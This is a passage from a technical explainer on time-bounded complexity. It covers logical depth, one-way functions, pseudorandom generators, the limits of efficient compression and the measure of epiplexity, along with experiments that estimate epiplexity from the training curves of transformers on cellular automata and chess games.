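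Bennett's blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) defines depth slightly differently. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps is itself compressible by at least s bits. If we treat programs as explanations of how the object arose, any explanation that takes fewer than d steps contains at least s bits of ad hoc assumptions.

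A string can be shallow for two opposite reasons. File A is shallow because its short program runs quickly. A typical file E is shallow because no program is much shorter than the file, and a program that stores the flips and prints them is fast. A deep string has a short program, but every program nearly as short takes a long time to run.

The string x_n is deep in this sense. For n = 1,000,000, every program with fewer than a million bits that produces x_n takes more than 2^1,000,000 steps, so the depth of x_n exceeds that number at every significance level up to about 998,000 bits. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) describes a related notion of depth, measured in bits, that fixes a deadline t and takes the difference between K^t(x) and K(x). For the same x_n and a deadline of 2^n steps, the difference is at least about 999,000 bits.

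A string is deep only if every short program that prints it takes a long time. *Organized Complexity* (2016) notes that it is easy to write a short program that computes for a long time and then prints a thousand zeros. But another short program prints the same zeros immediately, so the string is shallow.

Bennett suggested that the second million digits of pi might be deep, because they look random and the known small programs for them are slow, but noted that nobody had proved it. Depth is a matter of degree. If the programs in the table are close to the shortest, file C has a depth of at most 10^12 steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps per second, and file D has a depth of at most 10^8 steps.

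Bennett also wanted organisation to obey what he called a slow growth law, and depth does. A fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability if the process involves chance. Otherwise, running a quick program for the shallow object and then the fast process would produce the deep one quickly. But two shallow strings can form a deep pair. Suppose x is a deep string and r is a random string of the same length. Flipping the bits of r wherever x has a one gives another string, y. Both r and y look random and are almost certainly shallow, but comparing them immediately recovers x, so the pair is deep.

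### Running a description and finding one

K^t, Kt and logical depth all measure the time needed to run an existing description. *Organized Complexity* describes finding a near-shortest program for a string as a very different problem from running it.

Bennett calls an object cryptic if a near-shortest program for it is computationally difficult to find from the object itself. File D is cryptic as well as shallow if its generator is sound. The string x_n is deep and, at least to an observer who knows how we defined it, not cryptic. That observer can write down its short program at once but can't run it.

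The difficulty of working backwards also breaks a basic rule of Kolmogorov complexity. Without a time limit, describing two objects takes about the same number of bits in either order, if the second description can use the first object. Goldberg and colleagues note that this symmetry can fail under a time limit, and file D illustrates why. Suppose we know the generator. If we describe the seed first, it takes 256 bits, and the file then takes almost none, because the generator quickly produces it from the seed. If we describe the file first, it also takes 256 bits, since its best description is the seed. But someone who receives only the resulting file can't recover the seed in time, so describing the seed takes nearly another 256 bits.

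Nandakumar, S and Tiwari (2026), in *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems*, prove that the number of bits per symbol in the shortest polynomial-time descriptions of an infinite sequence equals the lowest rate at which an efficient decompressor must read its input to reproduce the sequence. They also compare this rate with a measure of how well an efficient gambler can do by betting on the next symbol. If one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute but hard to invert), the two measures differ for some sequences, so even a short description that runs quickly need not give an efficient gambler a corresponding advantage.

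## Limits on the time needed to find a pattern

The estimate of 2^283 steps for finding the seed of file D applies only to Levin search, and another method might be faster. Cryptographers have defined what it would mean for every efficient method to fail. No one knows whether any problem meets their definition, so most of the results below are conditional.

### One-way functions

A one-way function f can be computed in polynomial time but is hard to invert. If someone chooses x at random and reveals only f(x), no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding x or any other input with the same output. "Negligible" means that as the input length n grows, the probability eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. The function must be hard to invert on typical outputs, not just on a few.

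The best-known candidate is the multiplication of large primes. An ordinary computer multiplies two 1,000-bit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no known method lets it recover them from the product in a realistic time. A large quantum computer could, so cryptographers have also proposed candidates based on other problems.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass call this the most important open problem in cryptography. A proof would show that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find. If P were equal to NP, a computer could quickly invert any function that is quick to compute, because it can check a proposed input by computing the function on it. P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist, because the hard cases might be too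 rare for cryptography.

Levin constructed a function that is hard to invert if any function is, so the conjecture doesn't depend on any one candidate. His function reads the first log₂ n bits of its input as a program and runs that program on the rest. If some one-way function exists, then for large enough n, the program in a random input computes it with probability about 1/n, and an inverter will almost always fail in those cases. A standard construction by Andrew Yao turns a function that inverters only occasionally fail to invert into one that they almost always fail to invert.

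### Pseudorandom generators and the next-bit test

A test is any efficient program that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. Its advantage against a pseudorandom generator is the difference between its probability of accepting the generator's output on a random seed and its probability of accepting a string of coin flips of the same length. A generator is sound if every test has a negligible advantage, which is what it means that no efficient test can tell the generator's output from coin flips.

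Generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A sound generator that at least doubles the length of its seed is itself a one-way function. Almost no string of coin flips has a seed, so anyone who could recover seeds from outputs would have a test. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby proved the harder direction, that any one-way function yields a generator. The construction is simpler if f gives every n-bit input a different n-bit output:

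1. Choose two random n-bit strings, s and r.
2. Write down f(s) and r.
3. Count the positions where s and r both have a one, and add a final bit that is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even.

This turns 2n random bits into 2n + 1, and all but the last are perfectly random. Oded Goldreich and Levin proved that anyone who could predict the last bit from the others noticeably better than chance could also invert f. Repeating the procedure with f(s) in place of s produces more bits.

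These definitions describe what happens as seeds get longer, but file D has a fixed 256-bit seed, so "sound" has to mean here that no test using a realistic amount of computation has a noticeable advantage.

Yao also proved that one kind of test is enough. A generator is sound if and only if no efficient algorithm that sees the beginning of an output can predict the next bit with a probability noticeably above one half. A successful predictor is a test, because nobody can predict coin flips better than chance. The proof of the converse turns a test into a predictor.

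Suppose a test distinguishes the generator's m-bit outputs from coin flips with advantage ε. For each i from 0 to m, we form a string by taking the first i bits from the generator and the rest from coin flips. The probability that the test accepts changes by ε between i = 0 and i = m, so for some i it changes by at least ε/m when the ith bit switches from a coin flip to a generator bit. Assume that this change is an increase. To predict bit i, we write down the generator's first i − 1 bits, guess the next at random, fill the rest with coin flips and run the test. If the test accepts, we keep the guess, and otherwise we reverse it. The prediction is correct with probability at least 1/2 + ε/m.

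The factor of m doesn't affect the theorem, because a negligible quantity multiplied by m is still negligible. But the factor matters in practice. A test with an advantage of one half on million-bit files guarantees only a predictor that is right with probability 0.5000005 at one position. An arithmetic coder using a predictor this weak would save less than a trillionth of a bit.

### Why efficient compressors can't shrink the generator's output

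If a generator is sound, no efficient compressor shortens its outputs by much. Suppose an efficient lossless compressor saved at least 10 bits on half of the outputs. Checking whether it saved 10 bits would then be an efficient test for distinguishing the outputs from coin flips. Half of the outputs would pass, but by the counting argument in the first section, fewer than 1 in 512 strings of coin flips would. The test's advantage would be more than 49 percentage points, so the generator would not be sound.

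The same reasoning rules out smaller successes. A compressor that saved 20 bits on one output in a thousand would also provide a test for telling the outputs from coin flips, since fewer than one in 500,000 strings of coin flips shrinks by that much. Wee's *On Pseudoentropy versus Compressibility* credits this observation to Levin.

A compressor designed for this generator might work only on the generator's outputs and corrupt other files. The counting argument doesn't limit how many files a compressor can shorten if it loses information, so the test must also run the decoder and accept only if the original file comes back. All the strings that pass then have different short encodings, so again fewer than 1 in 512 strings of coin flips can pass. This version of the proof needs an efficient decoder as well as an efficient encoder.

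### Single strings and sources

The proof assumes someone chooses the seed at random after the compressor is complete, so it doesn't rule out a compressor built for file D in particular. Anyone who knows the seed can build one that reduces file D to a single bit and stores every other file with one extra bit. This compressor is fast and lossless, but it shortens the file from only one of the 2^256 possible seeds. A compressor with a gigabyte of stored seeds would cover about 2^25 of them, or one in 2^231.

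File D is therefore simple or random depending on whether the definition applies to a string or to a source. K, K^t and Kt apply to strings, and by all three measures file D is simple because a short, fast program produces it. Pseudorandomness applies to sources and is defined relative to observers with limited time. By that standard, file D comes from a random source. Shannon entropy also applies to sources but sets no limit on computation, so the entropy of file D's source is only 256 bits.

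The table compares the three approaches, using the earlier estimates of program length. If the generator is sound, the last column gives the average output length of the best efficient compressor designed for the source, not counting the compressor's own size.

| File | Short program (bits) | Entropy of source (bits) | Best efficient compressor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 01 repeated | 100 | 0 | 0 |
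| B: 10% ones | 470,000 | 469,000 | 469,000 |
| C: digits of pi | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| D: generator output | 10,256 | 256 | about 1,000,000 |
| E: coin flips | 1,000,100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The limit on computation makes a large difference only for File D. File C has a zero in the last column because its source always produces the same string, and a compressor can contain a program for pi. For the same reason, the digits of pi are not pseudorandom, even though they pass standard statistical tests for randomness. The definition covers every efficient test, including one that computes pi and compares the digits.

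### Counting the size of the compressor

We could apply a limit to single strings by counting the size of the compressor, including any built-in seed. *Compression Complexity* (Fenner and Fortnow, 2017) studies the trade-off between a compressor's size and how well it compresses, at first without time limits. It shows that for every m, a compressor of about m bits can reduce every string with Kolmogorov complexity at most m to its shortest program. This is surprising because there can be almost 2^m such strings, too many for the compressor to list.

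Their compressor stores only the longest-running program among all programs of up to m bits that eventually halt. It runs this program and counts the steps. Every other program of up to m bits that halts does so within that many steps, so the compressor can try them all and stop each one at that limit. It then outputs the shortest program that printed the file, or the file itself if none did. Nobody could use this method, because the number of steps grows faster than any computable function of m.

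A compressor size of m bits is close to the minimum. For any length n and any m up to n, Fenner and Fortnow construct an n-bit string that has a complexity of about m but that no compressor much smaller than m bits can shorten at all.

With time limits, the results depend on open questions. If P = NP, an efficient compressor could always find the shortest program that produces a string within a given polynomial time limit. But if one-way functions exist that resist even efficient programs with built-in data of polynomial size, no efficient compressor of polynomial size can shorten every string that has a short, fast program. This holds even if "short" means at most √n bits (1,000 bits for a million-bit file) and the compressor only has to save one bit. The proof shows that such a compressor could distinguish the outputs of a suitable pseudorandom generator from coin-flip strings, which the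 assumption rules out. It would shorten every output of the generator but fail to shorten a fixed share of coin-flip strings, because those have no shorter description.

### Recognising that a short program exists

Compressing a file requires finding a short description of it. A weaker goal is to determine whether one exists. The Minimum Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity problem, or MINKT, is to decide, given a string x, a length s and a time limit t, whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps, which is equivalent to K^t(x) being at most s.

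MINKT belongs to NP, because running such a program for t steps proves that the answer is yes. Goldberg and colleagues note that nobody knows whether it is NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP. An efficient algorithm for MINKT would mean that one-way functions don't exist. For example, it could check whether a file has a program of at most 20,000 bits that runs within 10^9 steps. The answer is yes for file D and almost certainly no for file E, so the algorithm could distinguish generator outputs from coin flips.

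Goldberg and colleagues warn that an efficient algorithm for recognising compressible strings need not provide an efficient way to find the short programs that generate them. For some problems, repeated yes-or-no questions do lead to the solution. For example, we could find a number's smallest factor greater than 1 by asking whether it has such a factor below a given bound and adjusting the bound after each answer.

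Liu and Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average". K^t is mildly hard on average if, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm computes it incorrectly on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The result holds for every polynomial time limit t that is at least slightly longer than n steps.

K^t is easy to estimate closely for most strings. Guessing n for every n-bit string is nearly always close, since among strings of a million bits, fewer than one in a million has a K^t more than 20 bits below its length. To break every candidate one-way function, an algorithm has to do slightly better than this guess.

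To show that hardness gives a one-way function, Liu and Pass define a function whose input is a number l and a string of bits. The function runs the first l bits of the string as a program for t steps, then outputs l and whatever the program printed. If we could invert this function, we could take a string z and try to invert (1, z), then (2, z), and so on. The first success would be at l = K^t(z), and it would also give us a program of that length that prints z.

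An inverter might fail on some outputs, but Liu and Pass use a counting argument to show that these can't include most of the strings whose complexity we want to know. Each n-bit string has a program of at most n bits plus a constant, so the function produces each string, paired with its correct K^t, with a probability of at least about 2^−n divided by a small multiple of n. An inverter that fails on a large share of strings must therefore fail noticeably often on the function's outputs.

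The other direction starts from a generator, whose outputs all have a low K^t. An algorithm that always computed K^t correctly could therefore be used to tell these outputs from random strings. But an algorithm that is right on most strings could still be wrong on every output of a generator like the one behind file D, which can produce only 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible files. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that lengthens its seed by only a few multiples of log n bits and keeps nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that the algorithm can't be wrong on most of them without making more errors than it is allowed.

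Their proof also shows that computing K^t, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string within time limit t, is mildly hard on average if and only if finding such a program is.

Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, obtains a similar equivalence for ordinary K, which puts no limit on how long the decoder runs. One-way functions exist if and only if some source that a computer can sample efficiently is hard to compress. Here, "hard to compress" means that every efficient compressor fails on more than 1% of strings x from the source to come within c × (log₂ n)² bits of K(x), where n is the length of x and c is a constant. For a million-bit string, (log₂ n)² is about 400.

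The proof relies on Bauwens and Zimand's earlier result that an encoder can compress x quickly if it knows roughly how large K(x) is. The encoder sends a random fingerprint of x that is slightly longer than K(x). The decoder runs all programs of up to the estimated length and picks the output that matches the fingerprint, however long that takes. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can estimate how probable a typical string is under its source, which gives the encoder the estimate of K(x) it needs. Estimating K(x) is the only part of the encoder's task that cryptography could make hard, because the encoder never has to find a program that prints x directly.

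### Patterns that observers can detect but not use

A test that distinguishes a source from coin flips doesn't necessarily help to compress it. Cryptographers study this with a quantity called pseudoentropy. A source has a pseudoentropy of k bits if no efficient test can distinguish it from some other source with k bits of real entropy. File D's source has 256 bits of entropy and, if the generator is sound, a million bits of pseudoentropy. Wee shows that efficient compressors can't compress a source to much more than log₂ n bits below its pseudoentropy. He then asks whether they can always reach that limit.

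Efficient compressors can't always shrink a source's output to near its pseudoentropy if everyone has access to a particular oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in one step. Wee's oracle contains a table that assigns a different random n-bit string to every k-bit input. It looks up the string for any input and checks whether a given string is in the table. The source picks an entry at random. Its pseudoentropy is only about k bits, since the oracle can be used to rule out almost any other string. Yet compressors of size s can save no more than about 2 log₂ s + log₂ n bits. With n equal to a million and s equal to 2^60, that is about 140 bits, even if the source has only 1,000 bits of entropy.

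This is because a decoder can produce a table entry in only two ways. It can query the oracle for the entry, but it must first find the correct input, and inverting a random table is infeasible. Otherwise, the encoding must contain almost all of the entry's bits, because the entry is random.

Recognising table entries allows a small saving. The encoder can delete the last 40 bits, and the decoder can try all 2^40 endings until the oracle confirms one. Wee describes a more careful version of this trick and shows that its savings match the limit up to a constant factor.

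*Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility* (Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin, 2007) replaces the oracle with a proof. The source outputs a pseudorandom string and a proof that the string came from the generator. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it gives no other useful information about the seed. Anyone can check the proof and so distinguish the pair from random bits.

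For a seed of n bits, the pseudoentropy of the pair is less than 3n + 1 bits, because there are at most 2^n strings and each has at most 2^(2n) acceptable proofs. For a seed of 4,000 bits, the limit is 12,001 bits. But no efficient compressor can reduce the pair to fewer bits than the pseudorandom string has, which might be a million. If file D came with such a proof, a reader could be sure that it had a short description but would still be unable to shorten it.

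This result requires fewer idealised devices than Wee's, but it assumes that everyone has access to the same public random string, which the source can't control, and that quadratic residuosity, a problem in number theory, is hard. The paper left open whether the separation holds without a shared string.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an efficiently sampled source can have a large gap between idealised and bounded compression only if one-way functions exist. Wee proves that without one-way functions, efficient compressors could come within a few multiples of log₂ n bits of the entropy of any such source whose outputs are all equally likely. Haitner, Mazor and Silbak (2022) prove a tighter bound for all efficiently sampled sources, which efficient compressors could then reduce to an average of less than two bits above their entropy.

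### Prediction

Prediction is closely related to compression, but it doesn't require finding the program that produced the data. Suppose someone applies a one-way function to a secret input and repeats the 256-bit result until it fills a file. After reading one copy, we can predict the rest without knowing the secret input. Those 256 bits are a good description of the file, even though the file was generated from the secret input.

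*Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) proves that if efficient algorithms can predict a source's next bits, they can also encode and decode its outputs efficiently. Compression saves a lot of space only if the predictions are good throughout the file. In Wee's example, the oracle lets us predict the last bit of an entry with certainty by trying both values, but it gives no practical help with the first bit.

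Impagliazzo and Levin studied the task of reading the start of an output from an efficient random process and continuing it with the correct probabilities. They showed that an efficient method exists for every such process if and only if one-way functions don't exist. If one-way functions do exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which give each input a random-looking label that no efficient learner can predict.

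### Symmetry of information and reading order

Whether an efficient observer can predict data also depends on the order in which it reads them. Without time limits, order hardly matters, because K(x) + K(y|x) and K(y) + K(x|y) both equal the complexity of the pair, up to a term of order log n. This property is called the symmetry of information.

The proof shows where time matters. Suppose the pair (x, y) has a complexity of k bits. Given x, a program can list every string whose pair with x has complexity at most k, and we can identify y by its position in this list. If the list has about 2^a strings, the position takes about a bits. Fewer than 2^(k+1) pairs have complexity at most k, so at most about 2^(k−a) strings can have lists that long. We can identify x by its position among these strings, using about k − a bits. The two positions together take about k bits.

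The argument describes y and x by their positions in lists that a computer can produce only by running up to about 2^k programs, which a decoder with a time limit can't do. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits both Longpré and Mocas and Longpré and Watanabe with the proof that symmetry of information fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist.

The failure extends beyond rare strings. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) reports that one-way functions exist if and only if symmetry fails on average for pKt, a version of Levin complexity in which the encoder and decoder share random bits. If one-way functions exist, symmetry also fails on average for Kt itself. Conversely, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, use the fact that a form of the symmetry would hold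 if time-bounded complexity could be estimated efficiently for programs with access to certain oracles.

For file D and its seed, the earlier calculation with K^t gave 256 bits in one order and nearly 512 in the other, but it limited only the decoder's time. A prequential code also limits the encoder's time, and the difference between the two orders is then far larger. If both sides know the generator and read the seed first, the total is still about 256 bits. If they read the file first, no efficient forecaster does noticeably better than chance, so the file takes about a million bits and the seed up to 256 more.

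Under the true probabilities, the total is 256 bits in either order, because the probability of a pair is the same whichever part comes first. But a forecaster that starts with the file would need the true probability of each bit given the bits before it, and calculating these probabilities would break the generator. Laplace's rule, from the first section, does not have this problem because its probabilities are equally easy to calculate in any order.

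Two large primes and their product are a more familiar example. A reader who sees the primes first can calculate the product, so it needs no further bits, but one who sees the product first needs extra bits for the primes unless they can factor it. A prequential code may therefore find no pattern in one order and a large one in another.

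## Separating structure from noise for an observer with limited time

The measures so far give each file a single number that combines its pattern and its noise. File E, which consists of coin flips, has the highest Kolmogorov complexity of the five files, although it contains nothing to learn. File B comes second with about 469,000 bits, nearly all of which record where the ones happened to fall.

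A file that compresses to an intermediate length is not necessarily structured. *Local Compositional Complexity* (Mahon, 2025) shows this with a string of zeros whose first part is replaced by coin flips. As that part grows from nothing to the whole string, the compressed length covers the full range from almost nothing to the length of the original, but the string is meaningless throughout. To measure structure, we have to split the description into a part for the pattern and a part for the noise, and count only the first.

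### Sophistication and effective complexity

Moshe Koppel's sophistication, a measure from the 1980s, separates structure from noise without a time limit. In its simplest version, we describe a string x by naming a set S that contains x and then stating which member of S it is. Stating the member takes about log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. If no program given S can identify x in noticeably fewer bits, x is a typical member of S. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) among sets S in which x is typical.

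File E is a typical member of the set of all million-bit strings. A program of perhaps 100 bits describes that set, so file E has almost no sophistication. File B is typical of the strings with the same number of ones, and stating that number takes only 20 bits. File D is typical of the 2^256 outputs of its generator, so the seed counts as noise and the file's sophistication is at most about 10,000 bits, the length of the generator's code.

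Effective complexity, which Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in 1996, is also the length of a description of an object's regularities, excluding its random features. According to Mahon, it generally requires someone to specify in advance which features count as structured. In a two-part code, the split between structure and noise is the one that gives the shortest total description.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe the split between structure and noise as a curve. For each model size, the curve gives the size of the smallest set containing the data x that a model of that size can describe. Adding one bit to the model can always halve the set by stating another bit of x, which leaves the total description length unchanged. If a larger model captures a real regularity, the set shrinks faster and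 the total drops. The sophistication of x is the model size at the last such drop.

Strings of high sophistication exist, but above a certain threshold nobody can prove that a particular string is one of them. This follows from a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, whose proof is much like that of the earlier result that no program can compute K. A program of perhaps 5,000 bits could search all the proofs in a system of axioms for one showing that a specific string has a K of more than a million bits, then print that string. If it found one, the string's K would be at most about 5,000 bits, which contradicts the proof. So if the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists.

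Every such system therefore has a constant L such that it can't prove that the K of any specific string exceeds L. The same applies to sophistication, which can't exceed K(x) by more than a constant because x is always a typical member of the set that contains only x. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, whereas the largest AI models hold terabytes.

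Highly sophisticated strings would also be of little practical use as examples, because the running time of their shortest descriptions grows faster than any computable function of their sophistication. Even the string x_n from the section on decompression, which takes more than 2^1,000,000 steps to produce from any short program, has a sophistication of at most about 1,020 bits.

Simply replacing K with K^t in the definition doesn't work. In another standard version of sophistication, the model is a program that turns the data part into x and must halt on every input. This rules out a general interpreter, which runs any program it is given as data, because some programs never halt. But an interpreter with a timer always halts, so under a time limit it can serve as the model for every string, with the string's shortest fast program as the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows that every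 string then has sophistication close to zero.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu, Yiding Jiang and colleagues proposed a different measure in that paper, in January 2026. It applies to sources, not to single strings. A model is a program that can do two things within T steps: calculate the probability of any given string, and draw a random string with those probabilities. From all such programs, we choose the program P that minimises

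|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

which is the program's length plus the average code length of the source's output X under that model. If several programs tie, we choose the shortest. The epiplexity of the source, S_T(X), is the length of the chosen program, and its time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the average code length.

The requirement to calculate probabilities rules out the generator's code as a model for file D. The code can produce files like D almost instantly, but to give the probability of a particular file, it would have to determine whether any seed produces it, which is infeasible if the generator is sound. The best allowed model therefore treats every bit as a fair coin flip.

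The table gives estimates for the five files, treated as sources. They use round numbers for program lengths, and a budget of 10^13 steps is enough to compute pi by the simple method.

| File | Epiplexity, 10^13 steps | Time-bounded entropy, 10^13 steps | Epiplexity, no practical limit | Time-bounded entropy, no practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 01 repeated | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B: 10% ones | 200 | 469,000 | 200 | 469,000 |
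| C: digits of pi | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| D: generator output | 100 | about 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 256 |
| E: coin flips | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

None of the files has much epiplexity under the realistic budget. With only two million steps, file C would look like file E, because no model could finish calculating the digits. With enough time to try all 2^256 seeds, the generator would become an allowed model for file D. The file's million bits of apparent noise would then become 10,000 bits of structure and 256 bits of noise. A larger budget can never increase the total of structure and noise, but it can increase or decrease either one.

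Both quantities also have conditional versions, for an observer who already has some information. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, gives the example of a simulator that generates artificial financial crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices has a lot to learn, but for an observer who has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can drop sharply.

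### Pseudorandom sources

The first of the two main theorems in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* generalises the result for file D. Suppose a generator produces n bits and no efficient test has an advantage greater than ε. Then, for any polynomial time limit, the output's time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε and at most n + c, where c is a constant, and its epiplexity is at most about c + nε. If n is a million and ε is one in a billion, nε is a thousandth of a bit.

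The proof extends the earlier argument about compressors by turning a model into a series of tests. For each whole number t from 1 to n, one test accepts a string if the model would encode it in n − t bits or fewer. By the counting argument for prefix codes, coin flips pass this test with probability at most 2^−t, so the generator's output passes with probability at most 2^−t + ε. Adding the bounds for the generator's output over all t shows that the model saves at most 1 + nε bits on average.

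Every model needs nearly n bits to encode the data. The fair-coin model has a total code length of n + c bits, and the best model's total can't be larger, so the best model itself must be very short. Because a candidate model can contain up to about n bits of built-in data, this argument requires the generator to be secure against tests that also have built-in data.

The theorem also means that a deterministic program can increase time-bounded entropy. The generator turns 256 random bits into a million bits that an efficient observer must treat as random. By contrast, a deterministic function can never raise Shannon entropy, and it can raise Kolmogorov complexity by no more than about the length of the program that computes it.

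### Sources with high epiplexity

By the second theorem, epiplexity under polynomial time limits grows at least in proportion to log n for some sequence of sources on n-bit strings, provided that one-way functions exist that resist programs with built-in data.

The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which use a key to give each input a random-looking label. For a fixed m-bit key, the source picks a random m-bit input and outputs it with its label, which has more than 4m bits. A model that contains the key predicts the label perfectly, so the total is about 2m bits, half for the key and half for the input. A model that can't predict the label has to encode it as noise.

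A short program may predict well for a few keys, but not for a noticeable share of them, because it would then distinguish the labels from random ones, which the assumption rules out. There are only about 2m programs of up to log₂ m bits, too few for every key to have one that predicts well. For at least one key, the best model must therefore be longer than log₂ m bits.

This guarantee is very weak. For strings of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20, and the theorem guarantees only some constant multiple of that. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth allows very little structure, far less than the power-law growth they see in some natural data. The bound is so low because the standard assumption is only that a test's advantage eventually falls below every fixed power of 1/m. The argument can therefore rule out only a polynomial number of programs, so it covers only programs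 with lengths of order log m. If the advantage were exponentially small, the same argument would give a bound proportional to m. The proof also doesn't identify a key for which the bound holds.

A more serious weakness of the example is that epiplexity counts structure that no efficient learner could find. Finzi and colleagues describe epiplexity as the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. In this source, that structure is the key, which no efficient learner can find from examples, because anyone who found it could predict the labels. The key still counts because the definition limits the time needed to run a model but not the time needed to find one. The practical estimates come closer to Finzi and colleagues' description because they include training time.

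### Estimating epiplexity from training curves

Nobody can search through all programs, so the estimates use neural networks as models. Writing out a network's weights would greatly overstate its description length, particularly for a large network trained on little data. A description of the training run that produced the weights is usually much shorter.

The simpler of two methods estimates the code length of the final network from a prequential code for the training tokens, such as characters or pixels. This code conveys both the data and the network, so the method subtracts the code length of the data under the final network. On a graph of loss during training, the estimate is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

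The area is the regret from the first section. It is about 10 bits for file B with Laplace's rule as the learner. It is close to zero for coin flips, because the loss never falls, and small for a simple pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. The area is large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

This estimate is not rigorous. The two code lengths are only upper bounds on the corresponding complexities, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The subtraction also relies on the symmetry of information, which can fail under a time limit. A program of the estimated length might exist but take too long to run.

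The second method, requential coding, avoids both problems by giving an explicit code for the network. A teacher network trains on real data, and a student network trains only on synthetic tokens drawn from the teacher. The sender transmits these tokens, and the receiver uses them to train an identical student. Any random draw from the teacher will do, so both sides can generate the same random candidates from the student's forecasts, and the sender only has to specify which candidate to use. The number of bits this takes depends on how much the teacher's forecasts differ from the student's.

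Suppose the teacher gives heads a probability of 10% and the student gives it 20%. An ordinary code based on the student's forecast takes 0.522 bits per toss, as in the first section, of which 0.469 are the coin's entropy. Requential coding takes only the difference, 0.053 bits, plus a few bits of overhead for each training step. The overhead is negligible if each step covers many tokens. Once the student's forecasts match the teacher's, further tokens add almost nothing to the length of the code.

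Finzi and colleagues apply these methods to many network sizes and training lengths. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and evaluating it on M test tokens takes about 2NM. For each compute budget, they choose the network size and training length that give the shortest total description of the network and the test data, and report the length of each part. Requential coding typically took 2 to 10 times as long as prequential coding. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger, but the two methods ranked similar datasets in much the same order.

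### Experiments with cellular automata

One group of experiments uses elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, and measured how well each network compressed a test set of 100 million tokens.

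Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row has moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Rule 30 produces irregular patterns, and the loss didn't fall, so the estimated entropy was close to its maximum and the epiplexity close to zero. Rule 54 produces complex but partly predictable patterns. Its loss fell slowly throughout training, and it had high epiplexity and moderate entropy.

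For rule 30, the estimate is very different from the value given by the definition. A short program can predict every row exactly by applying the rule 48 times to 64 cells. This takes about 3,000 cell updates, far less work than even the smallest network does for one prediction. Under the definition, the program's length plus the code length of the whole dataset is at most a few hundred bits, so both quantities are tiny. The experiment therefore shows what these transformers failed to learn, not what is unpredictable within the budget. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* lists the use of a single architecture as a source of error but says it should be minor in most cases.

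Another experiment in the paper shows that estimated epiplexity can depend on the type of network. Some networks directly predicted the result of 64 steps of rule 54, while others also wrote out every fourth row along the way. With small budgets, the direct networks gave shorter total descriptions, and their epiplexity rose with the budget. They were probably learning to recognise moving patterns and their collisions. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows did better. The estimated epiplexity then fell abruptly, probably because these networks had learned to apply the rule itself, which has a much shorter description.

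A model may also need more structure than the program that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, where the probabilities for each symbol depended on the one before it. Before each sequence, they listed these probabilities for some of the symbols and hid the rest. The generating program only had to follow the probabilities, but the networks learned both to use the listed ones and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. Estimated epiplexity was higher when the researchers hid some of the probabilities than when they hid all or none.

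### Chess games in two orders

The order of the data can also change its epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on up to about 5 billion tokens of chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the data put the moves before the final position, and the other put the position first. Computing the position from the moves is simple, but inferring the moves from the position is much harder.

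With larger budgets, the version with the position first had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With small budgets there was no difference, probably because the networks had learned only superficial statistics that both versions share.

The researchers then trained networks of 10 million parameters on 50,000 further examples for each of two new tasks. Networks from the two versions did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles. The networks that had seen positions first were clearly more accurate at the other task, which was to judge which side was ahead and by how much, choosing from nine categories.

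The result fits the hypothesis that data with more epiplexity teaches skills that transfer better, but the advantage might come partly from familiarity with the format. Each example in the second task begins with a position, as in the more successful version of the training data, whereas the puzzles are sequences of moves. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Text and images

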